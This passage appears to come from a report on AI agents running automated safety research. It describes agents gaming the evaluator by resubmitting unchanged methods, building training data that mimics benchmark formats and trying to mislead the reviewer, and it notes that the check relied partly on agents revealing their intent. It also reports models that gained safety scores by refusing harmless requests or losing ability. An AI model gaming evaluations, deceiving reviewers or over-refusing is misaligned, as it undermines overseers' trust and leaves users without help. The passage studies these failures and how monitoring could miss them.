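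A later check of 1,601 attempts by the agents still found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because the check relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

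The safeguards against loss of ability were looser. The evaluator rejected a method only if its score on a test of maths, general knowledge or following instructions fell by clearly more than chance would explain. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop of about 10 points could pass. The best methods scored lower on following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chance is unlikely to explain every one of these drops, so part of the gain in safety probably came from making the model less useful.

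The over-refusal check mattered most when agents tried to fix many problems at once. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, 12 agents worked on ten safety problems together. The evaluator scored 340 models they submitted and rejected 73 of them, 69 at least partly because they refused more harmless requests than the original model did. The highest score, 48.0, belonged to a rejected model, while the best accepted model scored 21.6. A leaderboard without that check would have ranked the less helpful model first.

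In the experiments on small models, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the winner with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. Anthropic's own models still filled every role, as researchers, monitors, auditors and judges. If these models share a blind spot, they could all miss the same failure. An outside referee with different tools might catch it.

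In the later experiment on a leading model, Petri could no longer serve as the independent test, because the agent had used Petri ratings to choose between more than 50 solutions. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.
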